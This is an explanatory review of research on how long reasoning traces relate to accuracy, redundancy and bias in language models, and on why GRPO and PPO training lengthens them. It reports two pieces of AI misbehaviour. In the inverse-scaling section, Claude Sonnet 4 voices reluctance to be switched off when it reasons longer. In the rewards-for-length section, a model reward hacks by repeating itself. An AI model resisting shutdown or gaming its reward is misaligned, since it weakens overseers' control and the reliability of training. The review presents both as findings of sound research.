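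The correlation between length and accuracy can even change direction within one model. On the 2025 AIME, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of +0.50 for gpt-oss-120b at low effort, −0.37 at medium and −0.96 at high. At low effort, the main danger may be that the model stops too early, so the longer responses are the ones in which it finished the work. At high effort, nearly every response has room to finish, and the longest are those in which the model got stuck. This isn't a general rule, however, because the smaller gpt-oss-20b had negative correlations at all three levels.

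### The same plan at different lengths

Two attempts at the same question can differ in approach as well as length. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, held the approach fixed too. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and about half of those models on grade-school problems as well. For each question, they paired a shorter response with one from the same model that was at least 1.5 times as long and followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked so that it would compare the reasoning rather than the results.

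In unpaired samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy correlated at −0.252. The link fell to about zero when the compared responses followed the same plan. Across 13 reasoning models that other developers trained independently of DeepSeek's distilled models, the longer response in each pair was on average 0.5 percentage points less accurate (confidence interval −1.0 to 0.0). Each pair shared both a question and a plan, so the comparison removed the effects of hard questions and bad approaches together. It doesn't show how much each contributed to the −0.252 correlation.

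Extra length did help in a few cases. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models were 1.9 points more accurate in their longer responses on MATH-500. Other groups' models with the same base model, teacher and training recipe showed no such benefit, so Wang and Reid attribute it to something particular to DeepSeek's released weights. Models without reasoning training also gained from length on the grade-school problems (7.9 points for Mistral-7B), but showed no clear gain on MATH-500. When Claude Opus 4.8 matched the plans instead, the results for reasoning models held up, but the MATH-500 estimate for models without reasoning training moved from +0.4 to −2.4 points, so that estimate depends on the judge.

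Wang and Reid also had a language model label the additional text in each longer response, without telling it which responses were correct. Restating and elaborating were no more common in pairs where only the longer response was right than in pairs where only the shorter one was. Checking was more common when only the longer response was right, both in the DeepSeek models and in the independent reasoning models. In the DeepSeek models, substituting a result back into the problem was also more common in those pairs.

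In their second experiment, they gave four models short and wordy rewrites of the same reasoning, again with the numbers masked, and had the models complete the answer. The wordy version usually raised accuracy, typically by 1 to 4 points. In a related test on six models, they padded the short version with fluent text that contained no reasoning, and accuracy stayed close to that of the unpadded version. A more detailed explanation of about the same length as the padded version did better on every model, by 2 to 25 points. Because the models were reading supplied text, this setup was less natural than the first experiment's, but the results agree.

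The same-plan comparison leaves out an important use of length, which is switching from a failing method to one that works. A trace that switches no longer follows the same plan as a short failed attempt, so the two aren't paired. The study is strong evidence that saying the same thing at greater length neither helps nor hurts much, but it doesn't measure whether extra tokens are worthwhile when they allow a change of method.

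### Better predictors than length

Feng and colleagues measured those changes of method. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps marked this way, so a trace that abandons 4 of its 16 steps scores 25%. In all ten models, answers were more likely to be correct when this fraction was lower, in both mathematics and science. Length and the share of text spent reviewing earlier steps were less consistently related to correctness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on reviewing, since its mathematics answers were more accurate when it reviewed more.

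Feng and colleagues also used the fraction to choose among answers. They picked the one with the lowest fraction from 64 responses to each 2025 AIME problem, which improved accuracy by about 5–13% over a random choice. Claude was probably not just picking out solutions it knew to be right, because it never saw the correct answers and was the weakest of the models at this kind of mathematics.

They then tested whether abandoned attempts cause wrong answers or are only a sign that the model is having difficulty. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers, deleted one failed attempt and everything after it, and had the model continue. In the comparison runs, the model continued from the end of the same failed attempt. Deleting the last failed attempt raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 16.5% to 27.3%. Replacing it with a short summary worked nearly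 as well, so a brief record of the failed method did little harm. Deleting the first failed attempt also helped, but replacing it with a summary preserved little of the gain for gpt-oss-120b.

This suggests that a dead end keeps influencing a model after the model has left it. The size of the effect is less certain because every trace in the experiment had ended in failure. Keeping more of a failed trace should lower the chance of success anyway, since it keeps more of whatever went wrong. Making the same cuts in traces that had ended correctly would help separate the two effects.

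Feng and colleagues found that how early the first failed step came hardly predicted whether the answer was right. This need not contradict the early-wrong-turn account, because their measure counts only attempts that the model abandoned. In the geometry example, the model never notices that it has misread "diameter", so that step would not count as failed. An early mistake may do little harm if the model catches it, but can spoil everything that follows if it doesn't. The failed-step fraction leaves out uncaught mistakes, so a trace can score zero and still be wrong from its first line.

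Chen and colleagues, at Google and the University of Virginia, looked inside the network instead. They applied the final layer's next-token calculation to each earlier layer, which gave a provisional prediction at every layer. For each token, they found the first layer where the provisional prediction came close to the final one, which they defined as a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.5 or less (identical predictions have a divergence of zero). If this happened only in roughly the last 15% of layers, they counted the token as a "deep-thinking token". Predictions for words like "and" usually settled early, while predictions for results after an equals sign often settled late.

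The share of deep-thinking tokens had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy across eight model configurations and four tests, compared with −0.59 for length. Preferring shorter responses would give a correlation of +0.59, so the improvement is only 0.10. These correlations mix easy and hard questions, so the difficulty problem from the start of this section affects both measures.

Their selection experiment is a fairer test because it compares responses to the same question. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b scored 94.7% by voting among the half of its 48 responses with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens, 92.7% by voting among all 48, and 87.3% by voting among the shortest half. The first method used about half as many tokens as the full vote, because the first 50 tokens of each response were enough to decide which to continue. Its gain over the full vote is less than one problem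 out of 30, so the reduction in tokens is the more convincing result. Calculating this measure requires access to the network's internal activity, and counting abandoned steps requires the raw trace. A customer who gets only a summary and a token count can do neither, so length is the only signal available.

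## How much of a reasoning trace is wasted, and when does it do harm?

Comparing whole traces can show that long ones tend to end in wrong answers, but not where the useful reasoning stopped. To find that point, researchers cut a finished trace after its first step, make the model answer from there, and repeat this with the first two steps, the first three and so on. The first right answer marks the least reasoning that was enough in that trace. If the model's final answer is also right, the remaining steps were unnecessary in hindsight, but if it is wrong, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one during those steps.

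### Right answers that models lose

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, ran this test on five models that reason about images and two that work with text alone. They treated each line of a trace as a step, and they also made the models answer with no reasoning at all. At each cut, they inserted the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer for the model to complete. They call it harmful overthinking when a trace reaches a right answer but ends with a wrong one. These are their results for the text models:

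| Model and test | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopped at first right answer | Right, then wrong | Steps, full trace | Steps, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 126 | 29 |
| Qwen3, 2025 AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% | 373 | 30 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% | 177 | 31 |
| InternS1, 2025 AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 514 | 145 |

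No real system can stop at the first right answer, because that requires the answer key. The gain from doing so is also not separate evidence of harm. A trace counts as a success under this rule if it was ever right, so

$$\text{accuracy when stopped} = \text{accuracy of the full trace} + \text{share that went from right to wrong}.$$

On the image questions, this gain averaged nearly 10 points, which was more than the models had gained from their reasoning training.

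Luck probably accounts for some of the harmful overthinking. GPQA questions have four options, and a model that guessed at random at ten cuts would pick the right option at least once in 94% of traces. Real forced answers depend on one another, but Qwen3 had an average of 126 chances per GPQA trace. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions with free-form answers (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing can't explain the AIME results either. But a model wavering between two plausible answers can pass through the right one without settling on it, and the method counts this as losing a right answer.

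When a model was forced to answer about 100 steps after first reaching the right answer, it was still right about 20% of the time. Traces that long are often ones where the model was already struggling, so this doesn't mean that 100 more steps would ruin most answers.

To see what went wrong, Caldarella and colleagues had another model compare the last point where the answer was right with the final text in 4,842 traces from the image questions. Faulty logic and misread images caused most of the changes, and arithmetic was not the most common cause for any model on any test. In one trace, the model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then switched its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

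### The share of the trace after the first right answer

Zhai and colleagues applied the same kind of test only to traces that ended correctly. If a trace has $N$ steps and the first $k^*$ are enough for a right answer, its redundancy is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}.$$

They measured this for 1,880 traces on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They then had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, answer from the same partial traces.

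| Model | GSM8K, model itself | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | MATH-500, model itself | MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step was enough in at least half of the traces. One MATH-500 problem states that the domain of $\log x^2$ is $x < a$ or $x > b$, and asks for $a + b$. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, but the first, which established that $x$ can be anything except zero, was enough, so the redundancy was 98.8%. On a problem about number bases, the same model needed all 45 of its steps, for a redundancy of zero.

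These figures partly reflect how easy the questions were. Zhai and colleagues never tested the models without reasoning, so if a model could have answered immediately, their method still counts the first step as necessary and the rest as redundant. From the easiest to the hardest MATH-500 problems, redundancy fell from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73.1% to 46.1% for its 7-billion-parameter offshoot, while the average number of steps DeepSeek-R1 needed rose from 1.6 to 19.

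GPT-4o-mini usually needed more of the trace than the model that wrote it, especially when that model was Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also have computed the answer before writing it down, while GPT-4o-mini needed the text to contain it. In that case, some tokens that were padding for Qwen3 would still have helped a reader follow the solution. The size of the gap is uncertain because the trace-by-trace comparison covers only 48 of Qwen3's 314 correct MATH-500 traces.

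A stricter measure is how far into the text the right answer first appears. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, call this the ratio of the first correct step. If the answer first appears in step 12 of 20, the ratio is 0.6. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on MATH-500. In more than half of its samples, each model wrote substantial unnecessary text after the right answer. In one example, the model took 500 tokens to reach the answer and then wrote another 452. The more capable models did little better than the weakest.

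Zhai and colleagues also deleted steps one at a time. On MATH-500, this changed the answer for only 80 of 8,507 steps. The other 99% may not all be removable together, because a trace that states a result twice can lose either statement but not both.

### Are the later checks worth anything?

All of these measurements require the right answer, which the model doesn't have. Suppose a model has the right answer to 80 of 100 problems after 300 tokens on each. It then uses 700 more tokens to check each answer, which corrects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and makes 2 of the 80 right ones wrong. Checking raises its accuracy from 80% to 88%, but in 78 of the 88 correct traces, 70% of the text came after the right answer and didn't change it. An observer with the answer key could have skipped those 78 checks, but the model couldn't distinguish them from the other 22.

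Stopping rules that don't use the answer key suggest that later tokens have some value. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average trace fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, so roughly the second half of the steps added about two points of accuracy. They also report that the right-to-wrong rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, which is hard to accept if these were shortened copies of the same traces. That rate plus the accuracy is the share of traces that were ever right. It rises from 76.6% to 82.7%, but cutting traces short can't increase it.

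A cruder rule did much worse. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the last number in two consecutive steps was the same. This removed 68% of the words on MATH-500 but cut accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before the final calculation.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more evidence against treating most of a trace as waste. It tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on hard multiple-choice questions, giving each model increasing percentages of its own traces. Accuracy rose consistently as the models received more of the trace, mainly because of the relevant content and not just the added length. This is compatible with high redundancy on MATH-500, since harder questions need more reasoning and this test also included traces that ended in wrong answers.

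A model might also have some ability to detect when it has finished reasoning. Huang and colleagues looked for this ability using a search that kept several partial traces at once, favouring those whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 92% accuracy with 2,213 reasoning tokens using this search, without consulting the answer key, compared with 84% and 3,126 tokens using ordinary sampling. However, the search may have worked by avoiding wrong turns, and the ordinary samples used unusually high randomness. The result shows that the model assigns high probability to some short, correct traces, but not that it can detect, partway through an ordinary trace, that its answer is right.

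Checks during a trace seldom change the answer, according to research cited by Hu and colleagues, although training on traces that include them made models' first attempts more accurate. One trigger for checking also seems unreliable. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that models form a guess as soon as they read a question and reflect more when their reasoning later conflicts with it. On a Chinese character-counting task, DeepSeek-R1's immediate answers were right 55.8% of the time and its reasoned answers 99.2%. Its traces were 32% longer when the conflict was larger. The model was often rechecking good reasoning because that reasoning conflicted with a poor guess.

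The redundancy figures are therefore best treated as upper limits on waste. How many tokens a model could save depends on how well it can tell, without the answer key, whether its answer is finished.

### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. They needed new tasks because accuracy stayed high with extra reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant details.

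They varied length in two ways. First, they asked for more or less reasoning, using a token budget for Claude and open-weight models and an effort level for OpenAI's. They also had each model answer every question five times and ranked its responses by length. Only the first method deliberately changes the amount of reasoning. In the ranked responses, an early mistake could have caused both the extra length and the wrong answer.

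The simplest task described two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two, but one to five irrelevant probability statements or Python snippets separated the description from the question. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As it was asked to reason more, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. In its traces, the model sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

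OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable when the distractions were probability statements, and it improved with more reasoning when they were code. With five probability statements, DeepSeek-R1's longest responses were 30% accurate and its shortest were 70% accurate, but asking it to reason more did not produce that drop. The gap may mostly be due to DeepSeek-R1 producing longer traces on questions it was already likely to get wrong.

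OpenAI's o3 had a different weakness. One version of the task worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes. For example, one question gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The models tried to solve the Birthday Paradox instead. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate on this version, apparently because they hid the resemblance to the famous problem.

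In another task, models predicted 500 students' grades from details of their daily lives. Study hours correlated with the real grades at 0.73, far more strongly than sleep or stress did. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours, but with a larger reasoning budget it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more reasoning, while several other models showed no clear trend. Showing the models 8 or 16 students with their real grades largely fixed the problem. The extra reasoning seems to have done harm mainly when the models had to rely on plausible assumptions instead of real examples.

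The last accuracy task used logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives where or does which job. Gema and colleagues conclude that all the models lose focus on them as they reason for longer, but their evidence comes mainly from the ranked responses. The longest responses tried every arrangement and second-guessed sound deductions. When they asked the models for more reasoning, the results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles.

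The models also answered questions about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this in 60% of answers when its reasoning was shortest and 47% when it was longest. For o3, the figure rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it barely changed. Sonnet 4's longer answers expressed reluctance to stop, though the model often questioned whether the feeling was real. Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline on this test, and most of the 14 other safety-related tests showed no clear trend. The result is not evidence that reasoning generally makes models want to survive, but it is a good reason to test a model at every effort level customers can choose.

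These models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. None of the 2026 studies in this section repeated Gema and colleagues' tasks on current models, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on a broad index don't show whether it has the same weaknesses. The exact percentages therefore describe only the older models. The general risk, that a model gives more weight to a bad clue the longer it reasons about it, is worth testing again on current models.

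Researchers at Apple reported a different failure in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). On puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Their reasoning also became shorter on the hardest puzzles, even though they had tokens left. A published reply argued that the models had hit output limits because the test made them list every move. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that fails to print 32,767 moves may still know the method. But output limits don't explain failures on puzzles whose solutions would easily have fit.

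### Longer traces and biased answers

In multiple-choice tests, some models favour an option because of its place in the list, a tendency called position bias. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) tested whether careful reasoning removes this bias, using 13 combinations of model and reasoning method. In 12 of them, questions with longer traces showed significantly more bias. TokenFeed's summary of the study, *The longer AI thinks the more it cheats*, gives correlations between trace length and bias of 0.11 to 0.41 after adjusting for accuracy.

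The study also cut traces at different points and let the models continue. When a small distilled model resumed from later points, the share of answers that shifted to a favoured position rose from 16% to 32%. The reasoning itself could cause this increase, but so could the difficulty of the questions. The later points were apparently measured in tokens from the start, so only long traces reach them. Those traces probably come from harder questions, on which an unsure model is more likely to default to a favoured position. The effect was also small in the full DeepSeek-R1. According to NeuronFeed, its bias score was 0.019 overall and 0.071 for the longest quarter of its traces.

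Reasoning models can still be less biased than other models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models several documents and varied the position of the one that contained the answer. Reasoning models performed more evenly across positions than models without reasoning. Reasoning can therefore make a model less biased overall, even if the model is most biased when its traces are longest.

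*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their numerical estimates, found the opposite correlation. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. According to the paper, this does not show that reasoning removed the bias, because the model's first estimate could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias. When that estimate fell on the side the model considered bad, the model tended to reason for longer and end up less biased.

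*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from four families for human-like errors of judgement, such as sticking too closely to a number mentioned earlier. The reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their average bias was slightly higher, by 0.031, but the confidence interval (−0.010 to 0.074) includes zero.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) suggests why the results conflict. It tracked how models' answers changed during reasoning on pairs of cases that should have received the same decision. As the reasoning continued, the models became more confident about both cases. Their answers to the two cases moved further apart if a biased argument had appeared in the trace, and otherwise stayed together or moved closer.

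## Why does training make models write more than they need?

When training rewards only the final answer, a correct response of 1,000 tokens gets the same reward as a correct response of 9,000. Even if the extra 8,000 tokens are checks that changed nothing, training makes those checks more likely next time, because one score applies to every token in the response. A developer can penalize length, as Microsoft did with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero included no such penalty.

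The maximum response length does penalize long responses crudely, since a response that reaches the limit before giving its answer earns nothing. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The traces grew until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy during training then fell because so many exceeded it.

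The lack of a length penalty explains why surplus text survives training, but for that text to grow, something must also make longer responses more likely than shorter ones.

### A flaw in the algorithm

The algorithm DeepSeek used is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and it is now a common choice for training reasoning models. Comparing each of the $G$ responses to a question with the group average gives that response its advantage, $A_i$. Training then adjusts the model to increase

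$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{L_1}+\cdots+\frac{S_G}{L_G}\right),\qquad S_i=\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big].$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $S_i$ is the sum of those tokens' scores, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. $S_i$ increases when the response's tokens become more likely if the advantage is positive, or less likely if it is negative. The "clip" term removes the incentive to change any token's probability by too much at once.

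Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out a problem with dividing each response's total $S_i$ by its length $L_i$. Take a group of four responses, two right and two wrong, so that the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Response | Score per token, divided by own length | Score per token, divided by a constant 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
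| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Under GRPO's formula, if one wrong response is ten times as long as another, each token of the shorter one is penalized ten times as much. Among right responses, each token of a shorter one is rewarded more. The model therefore learns to write shorter responses when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

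Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this argument overlooks the number of tokens. A response ten times as long gets a tenth of the penalty per token but has ten times as many tokens, so the total penalty is the same. They reach a similar conclusion by looking at the token that ends the response. Training makes that token less likely after a wrong answer and more likely after a right one. The two arguments are compatible. In the example, the ending token gets −0.01 in the short wrong response and −0.001 in the long one, so the model learns mainly not to stop early.

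Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of by each response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solved. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each version. In both cases, responses grew longer as rewards rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the rise in rewards had slowed, while Dr. GRPO curbed this later growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on five mathematics tests much shorter without lowering accuracy.

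Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. It does show that some of the growth was unnecessary. The early growth happened even with the correction, so it needs another explanation.

Liu and colleagues found the same flaw in all five open-source programs they checked for PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The programs divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Researchers had used some of these programs to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in length, so those reproductions don't rule out the flaw as a cause.

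It is less clear how much this bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect there, but that it is stronger in a later variant called GSPO. In *R²PO* (2026), after 100 steps of GRPO training, wrong answers on 100 grade-school problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212. Liu and colleagues predicted a change in this direction, but this one is small and comes from a small sample early in training.

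### Problems the model can't solve

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a small distilled model on four olympiad problems, chosen because the model always failed them. Every response received a reward of −0.5, yet the responses grew longer. Since none of the longer responses succeeded, success can't have reinforced the extra length.

Their explanation comes from how PPO assigns blame to individual tokens. A second model estimates, at each token, how well the response will turn out, and a setting called $\lambda$ determines how far back the final result reaches. At the usual value of 0.95, each token gets 95% of the blame given to the token after it. If the second model's estimates hardly change along the way, the blame for the whole response adds up to about 20 times that of the last token, however long the response is. In general, the average per token is roughly

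$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $R$ the final reward minus what the second model expected. If $R$ is −0.5, the average is −0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and −0.01 for one of 1,000. Failing at greater length therefore looks less bad to the algorithm.

Fatemi and colleagues support this by showing that the training loss (the quantity PPO minimises) fell as responses grew. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the loss is averaged over the response's tokens and would fall as responses grew longer, whatever caused the growth.

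With GRPO, the same kind of training had the opposite effect. If every response in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal about correctness. In this setup, only a penalty for departing from the original model remained, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. GRPO can increase length on a hard problem only if at least one response in the group succeeds.

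On easier problems, responses instead became shorter as accuracy rose. This happened with both algorithms on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model had initially solved 16% to 38% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the mix of problems determines whether responses get longer or shorter, and that large training sets keep pushing towards longer responses because they usually contain problems the model can't yet solve. Their experiments used only a few problems at a time. They also started from a model that already wrote very long responses, which may partly explain why the responses became shorter.

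### Rewards for length

Some researchers have rewarded length on purpose, hoping to encourage more thorough reasoning. Yeo and colleagues rewarded short correct traces more than long correct ones, but penalised long wrong traces less than short wrong ones. They wanted the model to keep working when it was unlikely to be right. Their reward scheme deliberately introduces a bias like the one Liu and colleagues found in GRPO.

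With enough training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to raise its score by repeating itself on hard questions, which made its traces longer. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task better. The model also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer approaches. Yeo and colleagues then penalized the repeated tokens themselves. The traces became shorter and the model did better on the tests, so the repetition had not been helping. In another run, in which the reward for correct answers rose with length, the traces grew very rapidly.

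*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports models exploiting rewards meant to encourage longer and more complex reasoning.

A reward for length can also arise by accident. Developers often train chat models on scores from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two responses people or other models would prefer. If the reward model tends to score long responses higher, the chat model learns to write more. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that this kind of training, using GRPO, doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses on a chat test from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of the training that took length into account raised the model's score on the same test from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the model did not need the extra text to improve.

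DeepSeek took precautions against rewarding length when it trained the finished R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the preferred and rejected responses used to train its helpfulness reward model had comparable lengths overall, and the reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning. These measures removed one incentive to write longer traces but didn't reward shorter ones.

### Copying long traces

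Many models learn to write long traces by imitation, either before reinforcement learning or instead of it. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of an example. A redundant check counts as much as the step that solved the problem, so the model learns to produce both.

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces from an earlier version of the model. DeepSeek kept only traces with correct answers and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. None of these filters removed unnecessary steps. The mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens and the coding examples 7,436.

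Fatemi and colleagues compared one of the small R1-Distill models, which were trained on R1's output, with an ordinary mathematics model of the same size. The accuracies below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers, and the token figures are averages over right answers only. MMLU-STEM consists of multiple-choice questions on science, engineering and mathematics.

| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy | Tokens | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy | Tokens |
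|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83% | 3,518 | 74% | 477 |
| 2024 AIME | 30% | 7,462 | 11% | 779 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40% | 1,577 | 56% | 382 |

The distilled model wrote four to ten times as much on every test, but was more accurate only on the two competition sets. The two models differ in more than the length of their training examples, so the table doesn't establish that length caused the poor MMLU-STEM result. The distilled model's accuracy on MMLU-STEM rose to 53% after further training on just eight mathematics problems, which suggests that it had already learned many of the answers. But it had also learned to write at length on all kinds of questions, including those where doing so didn't improve its accuracy.

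Imitation also teaches useful habits. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and another on short solutions from an ordinary mathematics model. The first scored above 70% on MATH-500 and was still improving as they added examples, while the second levelled off below 55%. Reinforcement learning then added three points to the first and almost nothing to the second. They also built long traces by prompting models to write one type of step after another, such as a clarification or a reflection, but models trained on these did worse than models trained on QwQ's traces. A developer therefore has good reason to copy long traces whole, even though they contain some padding.

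### How the habit reaches easy questions

Training also lengthens responses to questions that the model could already answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, collected questions for which every response in the group was correct from the start. The advantages on such questions are all zero, so they provide no training signal for GRPO. Responses to them still grew longer during training. Responses also grew longer with supervised fine-tuning, and on test questions as well as training questions.

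Wu, Chen and colleagues also counted words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce another round of reasoning. These words became more frequent on both hard and easy questions, though more so on hard ones. The researchers suggest this happens because the model uses the same weights for every question. When training on hard problems makes "wait" more likely, it becomes more likely on easy ones too, and after writing it, the model tends to keep reasoning.

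This convincingly explains why surplus text appears on easy questions. It is still unclear whether the habit was useful on the hard ones. The training used the standard GRPO formula, which divides by length, and a habit that grew because of that flaw would have spread to easy questions in the same way.

### Did R1-Zero learn to check its work?

DeepSeek interprets the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as a sign that the model was learning to reason better. A set of reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. During the same run, accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

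Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's bias may account for some of this growth, but two pieces of evidence count against it as the main cause. First, the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* scores each response as a whole and does not divide by its length, though DeepSeek's software may have differed from the formula, as the PPO programs did. Second, Liu and colleagues' own measurements show that between the base model and R1-Zero, the average right answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias should have lengthened wrong answers and shortened right ones. Part of the growth in right answers comes from R1-Zero solving harder problems, which take longer, but if the bias were the main cause, this growth would have to outweigh a large shortening effect.

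It is unclear whether the new text was useful checking. Liu and colleagues found that the base model already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, so training made such remarks more common but did not introduce them. They took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that did not. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. This is weak evidence that checking is useless, because a model probably checks more when an attempt is going badly, which would make reflection look less helpful than it is.

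Accuracy can also rise without longer responses or more frequent use of words like "wait" and "alternatively". When Yeo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH-500 score rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but it didn't use those words noticeably more. Its responses shortened, then lengthened, but never exceeded their original length. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small to develop the longer style, or that earlier training on short solutions may have held it back. The run also limited responses to about 4,000 tokens, far below R1-Zero's limit.

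Research summarised by Hu and colleagues gives more support to DeepSeek's interpretation. Base models that already checked their work and backtracked from mistakes gained a lot from reinforcement learning, while models without these behaviours gained little from the same training.

Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does not always lengthen responses. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), responses from Gemma models grew during training while those from Qwen Math models shrank, apparently because the Qwen models had started out repetitive. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about sound almost stopped writing any reasoning. Training seems to favour whatever length leads a particular starting model to right answers, and on hard mathematics that usually means longer responses.

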